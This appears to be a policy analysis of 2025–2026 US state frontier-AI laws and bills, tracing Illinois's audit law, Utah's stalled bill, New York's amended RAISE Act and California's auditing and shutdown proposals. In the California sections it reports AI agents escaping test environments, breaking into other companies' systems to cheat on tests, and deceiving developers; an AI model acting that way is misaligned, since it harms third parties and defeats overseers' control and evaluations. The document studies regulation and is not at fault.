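The bills that failed without explanation are very weak evidence, because a tracker shows the same result for a bill that ran out of time and one that legislators thought California's law had made unnecessary.

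### Illinois passes an audit requirement

SB 315 moved quickly. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill was a placeholder in the Senate from January 2025 until Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed its AI provisions on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. All five no votes were from Republicans, but other Republicans co-sponsored the bill, including the party's leaders in both chambers. Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

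In Illinois, 16 days were enough for a frontier bill once the leadership wanted one, although we would expect such bills to struggle to get committee time if attention had shifted elsewhere.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which covers the safety framework, the reports published with new models and the summaries of risks from internal use, and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must see unredacted versions of the published documents. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

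The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer "substantially complied," describing any material deviations and the reasons for them. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. If the auditor finds that a developer broke its framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

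Incident reports and whistleblower protection are in other sections of the law, so the yearly audit doesn't directly cover them. An auditor could still notice a missing incident report, because the company has to explain in its framework how it identifies and responds to serious incidents.

Suppose a company's framework promises to test how much each model can help with biological weapons and to delay release if the model scores above 80 out of 100. An auditor would look for records of the test and check that no model scoring above 80 was released on schedule. The company could pass the audit even if 80 was a dangerously high threshold. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, which helped shape the bill, called the law a huge step forward but told Dougherty that the next step would be to have outsiders judge whether models were ready for release.

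Illinois legislators also kept companies from avoiding the audit by choosing a weaker federal standard. Like California and New York, Illinois lets companies comply through an equivalent federal standard, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the standard must also require third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's. This condition would not stop Congress from preempting the law.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill for somewhat different reasons. OpenAI wanted state rules to be consistent. According to Dougherty, lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a common approach there would matter in other states too. Anthropic has asked states to adopt stricter rules until there is a federal standard (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

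The audit was probably easier to support because a company chooses the commitments that the auditor will check and has until 2028 to prepare. Illinois therefore doesn't show that legislators can impose an audit on an industry united against it.

Illinois had several rival frontier bills. SB 3312 and HB 4799 were close to California's law but added an exemption from public records requests for information about safety incidents. SB 3261 would have required a third-party audit and a plan for protecting children. HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, would have used developers' spending on computing to determine which ones it covered. Legislators instead passed SB 315, which requires an audit and includes a public records exemption, but does not require a child protection plan. It uses California's revenue threshold.

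The law Illinois passed was neither the weakest nor the broadest option available. Several Illinois frontier bills failed in 2026, in the same session that produced the strictest frontier law in the country, so a count of failed bills can be misleading.

Nothing in this history suggests that the California and New York laws made Illinois legislators think the problem was solved. They copied the definitions from those laws and added to the duties. But they also acted just after an event that drew attention to the problem. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to Mythos at the signing. Illinois might have passed a frontier law that spring even if California had none, but probably not in 16 days, because someone would have had to write the definitions first.

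### Utah and the one-sentence memo

Utah's HB 286 was closer to SB 53. The substitute text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required developers to publish public safety and child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and would have protected whistleblowers. Its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, is a Republican in a state that Republicans control.

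On 27 January a Utah House committee recommended HB 286 by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 12 February the White House sent the Republican leader of the state Senate a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). In the memo's single sentence, the administration said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." It gave no legal argument and suggested no amendments.

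Utah's H.B. 286 never received a final vote, and sources disagree about whether the White House memo came before the motion to postpone it. According to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*, the memo came a few days before the House majority leader moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means postponing it on the floor. PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Utah H.B. 286* (2026), dates that motion to 5 February, a week before the memo. The Better Utah Institute also lists the floor action on 5 February, and shows the bill going back to the House Rules Committee on 3 March, three days before the session ended.

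If those dates are right, the memo didn't cause the first postponement, but White House pressure may have. Axios' *Scoop* reports that officials had urged Fiefia several times over two weeks not to move the bill forward, and that one official had said nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy them. Those talks probably began around the time of the postponement. In that case, the memo would have helped keep the bill from coming back. House Speaker Mike Schultz said that he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the legislation.

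Legislative fatigue doesn't explain this outcome well. Utah passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to disclose when people are dealing with generative AI, but a committee still backed HB 286 unanimously. In his announcement, published by Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, Fiefia noted that most AI companies had already promised to write safety plans. He presented this common objection as a reason to make the plans compulsory.

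Fiefia was not discouraged either. He told Bloomberg Government (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026) that he expected the debate to continue in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill. Sponsors have reason to sound hopeful after a defeat, so the bill he files will be better evidence than this statement.

### Connecticut keeps the whistleblower rules

Connecticut's SB 5 is a 74-page law that covers frontier AI along with chatbots, hiring software and other subjects. Law firms have described its frontier provisions differently. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026) lists "frontier model governance" among the law's subjects, while Holland & Knight (2026) write that developers must investigate employees' reports of catastrophic risk and "take immediate action to eliminate dangers."

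The statute itself, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), requires less. Frontier developers may not punish safety employees who raise a well-founded concern about a catastrophic risk. By January 2027, large developers must have a channel for anonymous internal reports. They must update the employee on the investigation and their response, but the act does not require them to remove the danger. Brennen likewise found that Connecticut left out the risk assessments, incident reports and audits.

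The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to comply, which may matter more. The definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, but not a model escaping control, which California's definition includes. The new protection against retaliation might therefore not cover an employee who warned only about loss of control.

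It is unclear why Connecticut legislators kept the whistleblower protection and not the rest. The protection may have been the easiest part to pass, since it costs companies little and most frontier bills include it.

Another possibility is that California's law made the rest less useful. People in Connecticut can already read the safety framework that OpenAI publishes to comply with SB 53, so a second state gains little by also requiring its publication. An employee in Connecticut, however, may need a Connecticut law for whistleblower protection. This is a sensible version of the "already regulated" argument, and if legislators were persuaded by it, the first law did reduce interest in a second. But there is no direct evidence that anyone in Connecticut reasoned this way, and Illinois legislators passed the disclosure rules even though they could have relied on California's.

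### The executive order as a rival explanation

In December 2025, less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, but it created an AI litigation task force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws that were not "minimally burdensome." It also told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband grants from states with "onerous" AI laws, and the administration began preparing a list of such laws.

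Any effect of the first frontier laws is hard to isolate because legislators who met in January 2026 faced both the new laws in California and New York and the new threat from the federal government. If they then passed fewer frontier bills, either could be the reason.

Some evidence suggests that federal pressure discouraged state legislation. Brennen counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws of any kind by 1 July 2026, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. In Florida, bills the governor supported stalled in the state House, whose speaker said he preferred to let federal regulators lead. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government that people who hold a "choke point," such as a governor or a speaker, can be intimidated even when other legislators want to act. This resembles veto models in political science, with federal pressure changing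 what the person holding the veto will accept.

But the order's effects don't follow a simple pattern. Brennen found that 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control, a much smaller gap than one would expect if loyalty to the president were decisive. The effect of the threat to broadband money is also unclear, because the comparison depends on California. States that had enacted AI laws were due an average of $742 million in grants, and the others $921 million, which is consistent with states being more cautious when they had more to lose. But if California alone moves into the first group, as Brennen expected to happen later in the year, the averages become $874 million for states with AI laws and $780 million for the others.

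Those figures cover every kind of AI law, and frontier bills may have been more exposed to White House pressure. The order said that the federal government should not preempt some state laws, including those on child safety, but the White House opposed HB 286 even though it required child protection plans. A legislator in another Republican state could reasonably have concluded that adding child safety to a frontier bill would not protect it. Nebraska and Tennessee, both Republican-led, had bills that combined the two, and neither passed. White House pressure could explain this, but so could the ordinary difficulty of passing a bill.

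The order is a poor explanation for why a frontier bill did not become law in Virginia, where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers. It also did not stop Illinois, which, as Levi and colleagues note, acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

California's law could also have hurt later bills by provoking the White House. Axios reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had criticized SB 53 for adding to a patchwork of state rules, and that Utah's bill was similar to SB 53. However, the executive order named only one state, Colorado, whose 2024 law dealt with algorithmic discrimination. The White House would probably have issued a similar order even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53.

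### Do only modest bills pass?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes the outcomes to the bills' content. Its paper *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compares state proposals through June 2026 and concludes that the most demanding have failed to gain traction, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" have become law.

Considerable evidence supports this. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which required a shutdown capability, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included one. Drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required third-party evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement from both. Michigan's bill, which would require an audit, was not close to approval in June, and CSIS thought the audit requirement might be removed before the bill passed.

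If CSIS is right, companies tolerate a transparency-only law because they already do what it requires, and they would fight a stronger law whether or not the modest one existed. A stronger law may therefore not follow even though the first one discouraged nobody, which would look much like legislative fatigue to an outside observer.

The Illinois law is a problem for this reading because it required an audit that California and New York had dropped. CSIS calls the audit a hard obligation but doesn't revise its general conclusion that legislation "mirrors industrial practice." Yearly independent audits of compliance were not standard practice in the spring of 2026, and trade groups complained that hardly anyone was qualified to do them. The audit is arguably modest, since it checks only whether a company keeps its own promises, and the two best-known developers accepted it. But their acceptance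 doesn't show that such audits were already industry practice.

Modest bills also failed. HB 286 would mostly have required AI companies to write plans they had already promised, and the White House opposed it without naming any provision it disliked. In Massachusetts, S. 2630 copied California's text, but the legislature did not enact it as a separate bill. A House member proposed similar text in *Amendment #166 to H5562*, but the House passed its economic development bill without any frontier provisions. How closely a bill followed industry practice therefore did not by itself determine whether it passed.

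The outcomes better fit a narrower version of the CSIS reading, in which a bill that goes beyond current practice can pass if some of the largest developers support it and nobody with a veto is determined to stop it. Illinois's bill met both conditions, while Utah's failed the second. A first law could still matter under this version, because developers that already have procedures for complying with SB 53 may find a small addition easier to accept.

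### How far nine cases can go

Illinois shows that a legislature could still see a need to act after California had. California's action may have made other states less likely to act, and such an effect could easily go unnoticed.

One of the nine states (11%) enacted a full frontier law. If each state had the same independent chance of enacting one, that result is consistent with a true chance anywhere from under 1% to about 48%. Nine states are therefore too few to detect an effect that cut the chance from 30% to 15%.

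A comparison with 2025 isn't much better. At least five states had frontier bills that year, and two of them, California and New York, enacted laws. That is a higher rate than the one in nine for 2026, but if the true rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 27% of the time. The states most eager to regulate had also already acted by 2026, so the rate would probably have fallen even if their laws had influenced no one.

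Outcomes in different states aren't independent, since an event like the Mythos release could raise the chance of a law in all of them at once.

The text of the bills is somewhat more informative than their number. In several states, sponsors used California's definitions and added requirements, such as an audit or a child protection plan. This fits the foothold view, but introducing a bill is easy, and these bills came from the legislators most interested in AI. Any legislators who lost interest after California acted would not have introduced a bill.

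### The unfinished case in Massachusetts

Massachusetts is a harder test of the CSIS reading because its Senate proposal goes well beyond the Illinois law and has divided the companies that supported that law. It also shows that a frontier bill can be strengthened after it has been weakened. Senator Barry Finegold's original bill, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, would have required a kill switch for the highest-risk models. S. 2630 then replaced it with a copy of California's law. In July 2026 the Senate made the proposal stricter again, partly through *Text of amendment (471)*, which added published risk reports. The Senate's summary, on Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* page, describes the same amendment as providing for independent verification.

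The Senate proposal includes a yearly compliance review like the one in Illinois. Outside evaluators would also have to assess the catastrophic risks of each leading company's frontier models at least once every 120 days. They would judge the danger themselves rather than rely on the developer's framework. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

In the earlier example, a company delays release only if a model scores above 80. An Illinois auditor would check whether the company kept to that threshold, while a Massachusetts evaluator could say that a model scoring 60 was already dangerous.

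Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country," according to Ryan. OpenAI prefers that states adopt a uniform standard in line with the Illinois law. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking apart and rebuilding the engine. He also argued that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers fear.

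OpenAI's position is the clearest case from 2026 of an earlier state law being used as an argument against a stricter one. OpenAI supported an audit requirement in Illinois as a step beyond California's law, then cited the Illinois law as the point where other states should stop. The Illinois law was less than two months old when Ryan's article appeared. OpenAI might have opposed reviews every 120 days even without the Illinois law, since they would be far more demanding than a compliance audit. But it would have had to argue mainly about their cost and usefulness, and could not have pointed to an alternative already signed into law.

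The proposal may still fail for reasons unrelated to AI. It is part of a $575 million borrowing package, and Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that senators also attached a controversial change to a voter-approved tax rebate law. The House had passed its own version 148 to 2. Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026) reports that six negotiators, including Finegold, have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. In early December the chief House negotiator said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 of the bills then under negotiation.

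Both chambers have to agree by 5 January 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills expire. Governor Maura Healey, who left frontier rules out of her original proposal, would then have to accept the result. If the whole package expires in a dispute over taxes, that will be almost no evidence about fatigue. If the negotiators instead keep the yearly compliance review and drop the 120-day risk reviews, the Illinois law will look much more like the upper limit of what states will require.

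## California and New York after their own laws

Legislative fatigue should be easiest to find in California and New York, the only states that have held a regular session since their governors signed a frontier AI law. Neither legislature dropped the subject. In New York, the senator who sponsored the RAISE Act proposed a compulsory audit seven weeks after Governor Hochul signed the amendment that weakened the act. California legislators passed two laws about AI auditors in 2026, but neither requires any company to hire one. In December, after a summer and autumn of alarming incidents, they introduced much stricter bills, none of which is law yet.

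### What New York took out of its bill

New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, about three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version contained a substantive mandate that barred large developers from deploying a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." The maximum penalty was $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, developers also had to have appropriate safeguards against such a risk and keep safety-test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

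The chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), repeals the whole 2025 article and replaces it. A developer must now describe how it reviews risks before deploying a model and follow that process, but it decides for itself how much risk is too much. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation has fallen from 6% of revenue to 0.6%.

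The amended law does not require audits, but sources disagree about whether the bill that passed in June did. eWeek lists third-party audits among that bill's duties. MultiState reports that the bill required them when it was introduced, and that neither state's final law does. Hunton describes a yearly review that the developer carries out itself, so eWeek was probably relying on an earlier draft. Under the amended law, a developer must report with each new model how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that involved none could apparently report that and comply.

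### Whether California's law limited New York's

Newsom signed SB 53 after the New York legislature passed RAISE but before Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. Hochul then had the legislature replace the core of its bill with California's text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect," the tendency of other places to copy California's rules. California's weaker law appears to have capped New York's stronger one.

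But Hochul would probably have weakened the bill anyway, since she had reportedly threatened to veto it and was under pressure from technology firms and the White House. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before any state had a frontier AI law he could point to.

California's law is more likely to have determined what replaced the ban. Hochul could offer the text of SB 53, which another Democratic governor had signed and the largest companies would have to obey anyway. Without it, the negotiators would have had to write their own compromise, which might have been a narrower ban. SB 53 may even have saved RAISE, since Hochul might have vetoed the bill if she had no acceptable alternative.

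SB 53 also meant that New York would lose less from a veto, because anyone there can read the frameworks that companies publish for California. In the veto model, this makes the outcome of a veto slightly better for the governor, which strengthens her bargaining position.

Hochul didn't treat California's text as a strict upper limit, since New York's law adds to it, for example by setting a shorter deadline for incident reports. But these additions all concern disclosure or administration, so they don't show that she was willing to go beyond transparency.

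None of this is legislative fatigue in the usual sense. New York legislators had already voted for the ban and showed no sign of losing interest in it between June and December. Their governor was the obstacle, and she used California's law as a convenient limit on how far New York's would go. OpenAI later used the Illinois law in much the same way in Massachusetts.

### An audit bill from the same sponsor

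The amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. On 15 May, four days after the Illinois audit text appeared in SB 315, Senator Gounardes introduced an audit bill in New York. His bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would require every large developer to hire an outside verifier each year to check whether it had followed its safety framework.

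| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 | With Gounardes's audit bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed if the developer follows its own framework | No change |
| Safety tests | Records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results | A verifier also sees the unredacted documents |
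| Outside audit | Probably none | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Gounardes's bill would go somewhat further than the Illinois law. The verifier would have to identify where the framework lacked the detail needed to assess compliance, and judge whether the company's redactions were legitimate. It would also have to report any public statement about catastrophic risk that its findings contradicted. The first duty addresses the vague promises that the NYU Stern center criticized, though a company could still set itself easy targets.

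Until 2029, a company could choose any verifier with which it had no financial ties. After that, it would have to choose one accredited by the office that RAISE created. The office would also decide how much access verifiers get, and could bar verifiers' staff from taking jobs with AI developers for a period afterwards. So the proposed second law depends on an institution the first one created, as the foothold view predicts. If passed promptly, the bill could have started the audit duty on 31 January 2027, eleven months before the one in Illinois.

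One senator's bill is weak evidence about a whole legislature, especially when it is filed a few weeks before the session normally ends in June, but it is better evidence about campaigners. If a partial victory satisfies a campaign, its supporters should pause afterward, and the best-known supporter of RAISE in the Senate didn't. MultiState had expected advocates to seek audits in both states once the first laws were in place.

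The amended law also requires the new office to send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with any updates it recommends, which could prompt later changes. The reports don't begin until January 2028, a long wait in this field, and the office is starting from almost nothing. Spangler reported the office's first full-time hire only in September 2026.

### California's two voluntary laws

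Campaigners in California also kept seeking more regulation. In January 2026, less than four months after Newsom signed SB 53, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) assessed a proposed ballot initiative to create an independent state commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies. A ballot initiative bypasses the legislature, so this doesn't show that legislators wanted to do more.

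The legislature took up auditing instead. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, concerns who is qualified to judge whether an AI system is safe, and by what standard. In the June 2026 version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a seven-member commission would write minimum and advanced standards. Auditors would use the minimum standards to check whether a system complied with California law, and the advanced standards to check whether it went substantially beyond the law and whether its remaining risk was appropriate for its intended purpose. An auditor with the expertise to apply the advanced standards could become an independent verification organization.

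The companion bill was AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The June version of SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 also became law.

Newsom signed both bills in September. The Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks* describes SB 813 as the country's first framework for independent assessments of this kind. But frontier developers can choose not to use it. In the June version, failing to meet a standard did not by itself make anyone liable. Later in September, Newsom asked state agencies to study whether to make verification compulsory, which suggests that the law he had signed did not.

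This is the best evidence from either state for the milder fatigue claim. The Illinois legislature, with no frontier law in place, required an audit in May. By the end of August, California's legislature, which had already passed SB 53, had only made audits easier to arrange. One would expect such a modest, voluntary follow-up if SB 53 had persuaded legislators that the main job was done.

However, California showed the same reluctance before SB 53 became law, so the law can't have caused it. Legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 itself in 2025, when no earlier statute could have made them complacent. The companies and trade associations that resisted audits then were still active in 2026, and trade associations opposed even the voluntary bill.

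The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is also evidence against fatigue. It lists SB 53 under existing law, as such documents must, but does not treat it as a reason to stop legislating. The committee notes that California had enacted none of the several bills proposing independent audits, and that this gap was becoming more significant as industry and other states came to support such requirements. It quotes a June essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency" and called for compulsory outside testing. The committee used the existing rules to show what was missing, which is nearly the reverse of the "already regulated" argument.

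The Senate passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7, so a large majority was willing to return to AI safety within a year of SB 53. The vote gives little indication of how many of the 31 would have supported a mandatory audit.

### Newsom's change of position

The July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face turned out to be one of many. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes several cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped test environments and attacked other organizations' systems. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and several industry leaders endorsed Amodei's call to slow development.

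On 18 September Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, sometimes unnoticed for months, and calls from within the industry for stricter regulation. The order set deadlines for implementing the two new auditing laws, including 1 May 2027 for publishing the criteria that independent verification organizations must meet. It also gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four changes to the law, including the "kill switch" that Newsom had vetoed as part of SB 1047. Kuang calls this a "change of tune."

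Three of the four proposals depended on the verification organizations that SB 813 had created only weeks before. These organizations would work on site at large developers, check the documents that SB 53 requires, and repeatedly test whether the kill switch worked. Opponents of SB 315 in Illinois had complained that no credible auditing profession existed. California had started to build one through a voluntary law, and then proposed to make its use compulsory. Newsom treated the voluntary scheme as preparation for compulsory verification, though it could have given opponents another reason to say that the state had done enough.

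Legislators were moving in the same direction. On 27 October an Assembly committee held an oversight hearing on the results of SB 53 and questioned company executives about losing control of AI agents. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as the legislature returned. It also reports that Anthropic, a frontier developer, had written to Newsom that month saying courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. Neither SB 53 nor Newsom's order included that power.

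The agency's 85-page report came out on 18 November and went further than the order had asked.

| Subject | California law in September 2026 | What the order asked about | What the November report recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company writes its own framework | Independent checks on frameworks and risk assessments | Baseline standards set by the state |
| Outside testing | Voluntary | Verifiers on site at large developers | Compulsory during training, development and deployment |
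| Shutdown | No requirement | A kill switch that outsiders test | Verified shutdown plans, and state power to order a shutdown |
| Incident reports | Mainly incidents involving injury or a heightened catastrophic risk | A wider range of loss-of-control incidents | Expanded reporting |
| Self-improving AI | No limit | Nothing | State power to cap its development and use |

The last row refers to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more capable successor. The order did not mention it, and two months later the state proposed to limit it.

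Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), a repost of the governor's own press release, quotes several enthusiastic advocates, including Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the report "excellent." AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or act under his existing powers. A governor's office selects the reactions it publishes, so the release isn't a fair sample of opinion, but it does show that groups that might have tired of the subject after SB 53 were pressing for more.

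### The December bills

On 1 December Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that he planned another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed. One proposal came from McNerney, who wrote SB 813 and now wanted state safety standards and compulsory evaluations.

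Senator Josh Becker had announced another, a "pacing" bill, in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. He introduced it on 7 December, the first day of the new session, as the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Attorney General Rob Bonta is one of its sponsors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives its main provisions:

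- Leading developers would publish monthly reports showing how much computing power they spend on safety and how much on advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.
- The state would cap the share of computing power that a developer may devote to recursive self-improvement.
- A developer would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.
- The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

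Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them. The temporary moratorium that KTVU reported may be the waiting period, since a cap on computing power would be a moratorium only if the state set it at zero.

A cap on the share of chips used for self-improvement doesn't limit the total number used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cap is 20% and a developer has 1 million chips, so it can use 200,000 for self-improvement. If it buys another million, it can use 400,000 and still comply. The Office of Emergency Services could respond by lowering the cap to 10% at its next quarterly review. The office would also need a workable definition of self-improvement, because a model that helps engineers write ordinary training software is arguably already helping to build its successor. This is presumably one reason the bill requires independent evaluators.

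If the legislature passes anything close to this, it will have gone from requiring disclosure to limiting development in a single step. But the bill has only just been introduced, and most of the California bills that Nebhnani counted in 2025 failed, though they probably would have required much less of the companies.

### Whether SB 53's disclosures led to the new bills

The new bills followed much new evidence, as supporters of SB 53 had hoped, but most of that evidence doesn't seem to have come from the law's disclosures. The public learned about the hacking incidents and other dangers from companies, journalists and a departing employee, and the state has not yet published its first summary of incident reports.

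Some of the incidents may not have been reportable. New York's amended law, which copies much of California's text, counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise, a model that evades its controls generally counts only if it deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and only outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behavior. A model that breaks into another company's computers to cheat on a test injures nobody, and lawyers could dispute whether it meets the other conditions.

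California's order calls for a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers the "recently reported incidents," evidently because Newsom doubted that the existing one did. In November Bonta sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to secure and monitor its tests, and Focal News reports that the company has acknowledged 79 incidents besides the original breaches. If a reporting law can miss events like these, that is a good argument for amending it, so SB 53 helped make the case for stricter rules partly through its inadequacy.

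SB 53 also helped in more constructive ways. It requires companies to write the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that the order proposes to have independently checked. It also gave the Assembly a reason to hold the October hearing. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports, advised on the November recommendations and would run the controls in Becker's bill. The office may have learned something from the companies' reports that the public doesn't know, but nobody has said so.

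On 10 November, in the Carnegie Endowment's work on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues named outside evaluation, incident reporting and recursive self-improvement as areas where California needed to do more. Eight days later, the state's report covered all three. Michael Chen, one of the co-authors, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 gave specialists a reason to study how a state could supervise frontier developers, and the state has begun to hire them. This resembles the policy feedback that Peters and Hogwood describe.

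### Fatigue, a reluctant governor or neither

If SB 53 did tire California's legislators, the effect was short. Newsom ordered a search for stronger measures less than a year after signing the law, and legislators worked on auditing for much of that time, so it is hard to call this a lull. At most, they avoided compulsory duties until the autumn, when the incidents changed their minds.

The governor's views explain the sequence at least as well. California's legislature had already shown that it would pass binding rules by passing SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. In September 2026 he asked for the kill switch himself, and within eleven weeks four lawmakers had bills ready. Legislators would have moved about this fast if they had been waiting for the governor, and would probably have needed more persuading if they had believed that SB 53 had solved the problem.

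This doesn't prove that legislators had been waiting, since the same incidents that alarmed Newsom must have alarmed them too. There is also no direct evidence that fear of a veto kept SB 813 voluntary. Legislators who felt little urgency could have written the same modest bill.

Newsom's own change of view is easier to explain, and SB 53 doesn't seem to have delayed it. Hochul began talking about a kill switch in the same month, less than a year after she cut a ban out of New York's bill. Both governors could have pointed to their existing transparency laws to resist new demands, but neither did. The incidents are the obvious common cause, and they may have hidden any weaker influence the first laws had in discouraging further regulation. Nobody can tell from these events whether the two states would have required audits in the spring of 2026 if they had passed nothing in 2025.

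Newsom's enthusiasm also counts for a little less because he leaves office in January and will likely run for president in 2028. He can recommend strict rules without having to sign them or live with the consequences. The decision will fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who said in November that he would move quickly to put "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" into law.

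According to Wolffe, Becerra is also likely to decide whether to call a special session, and laws passed in one could take effect immediately. In the regular session, legislators could still be working on the bills late next summer, a year after the incidents that prompted them. Downs's account of how public attention fades suggests the companies would face much less pressure by then.

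## Which AI subjects lawmakers turned to in 2026

State legislators passed many more laws in 2026 on companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support, than on frontier AI. But frontier AI bills became more common nationwide after 2025, when they should have become rarer if legislators had turned away from the subject because California and New York had already acted. The drop should have been steepest in those two states, where the evidence is harder to interpret.

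### More bills, slightly fewer laws

By 1 July 2026, states had enacted 109 AI laws, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. These figures come from Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy and also found the drop from 39 states to 29. The full-year comparison could look different, because states enacted about a quarter of 2025's 159 AI laws after 1 July. The center normally publishes full-year totals in December.

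Part of the drop comes from the legislative calendar. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas held no session in 2026 (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws*, 2026). The 39 states that passed laws in the first half of 2025 averaged about three each, so four typical states would account for about 12 laws, which is the whole drop. But they would account for only four of the ten-state decline in the number of states passing laws.

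MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 AI bills in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, reports more than 1,500 for 2026 in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). But most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. If the 2026 total includes bills left over from 2025, growth was smaller than these figures suggest.

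| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills | 1,208 | More than 1,500 |
| AI laws enacted by 1 July | 121 | 109 |
| Data-center laws enacted by 1 July | 27 | 28 |
| Companion-chatbot laws | 2 in the whole year | 14 by 1 July |
| States with frontier bills | At least 5 | At least 11 |
| Full frontier laws | 2 | 1 |

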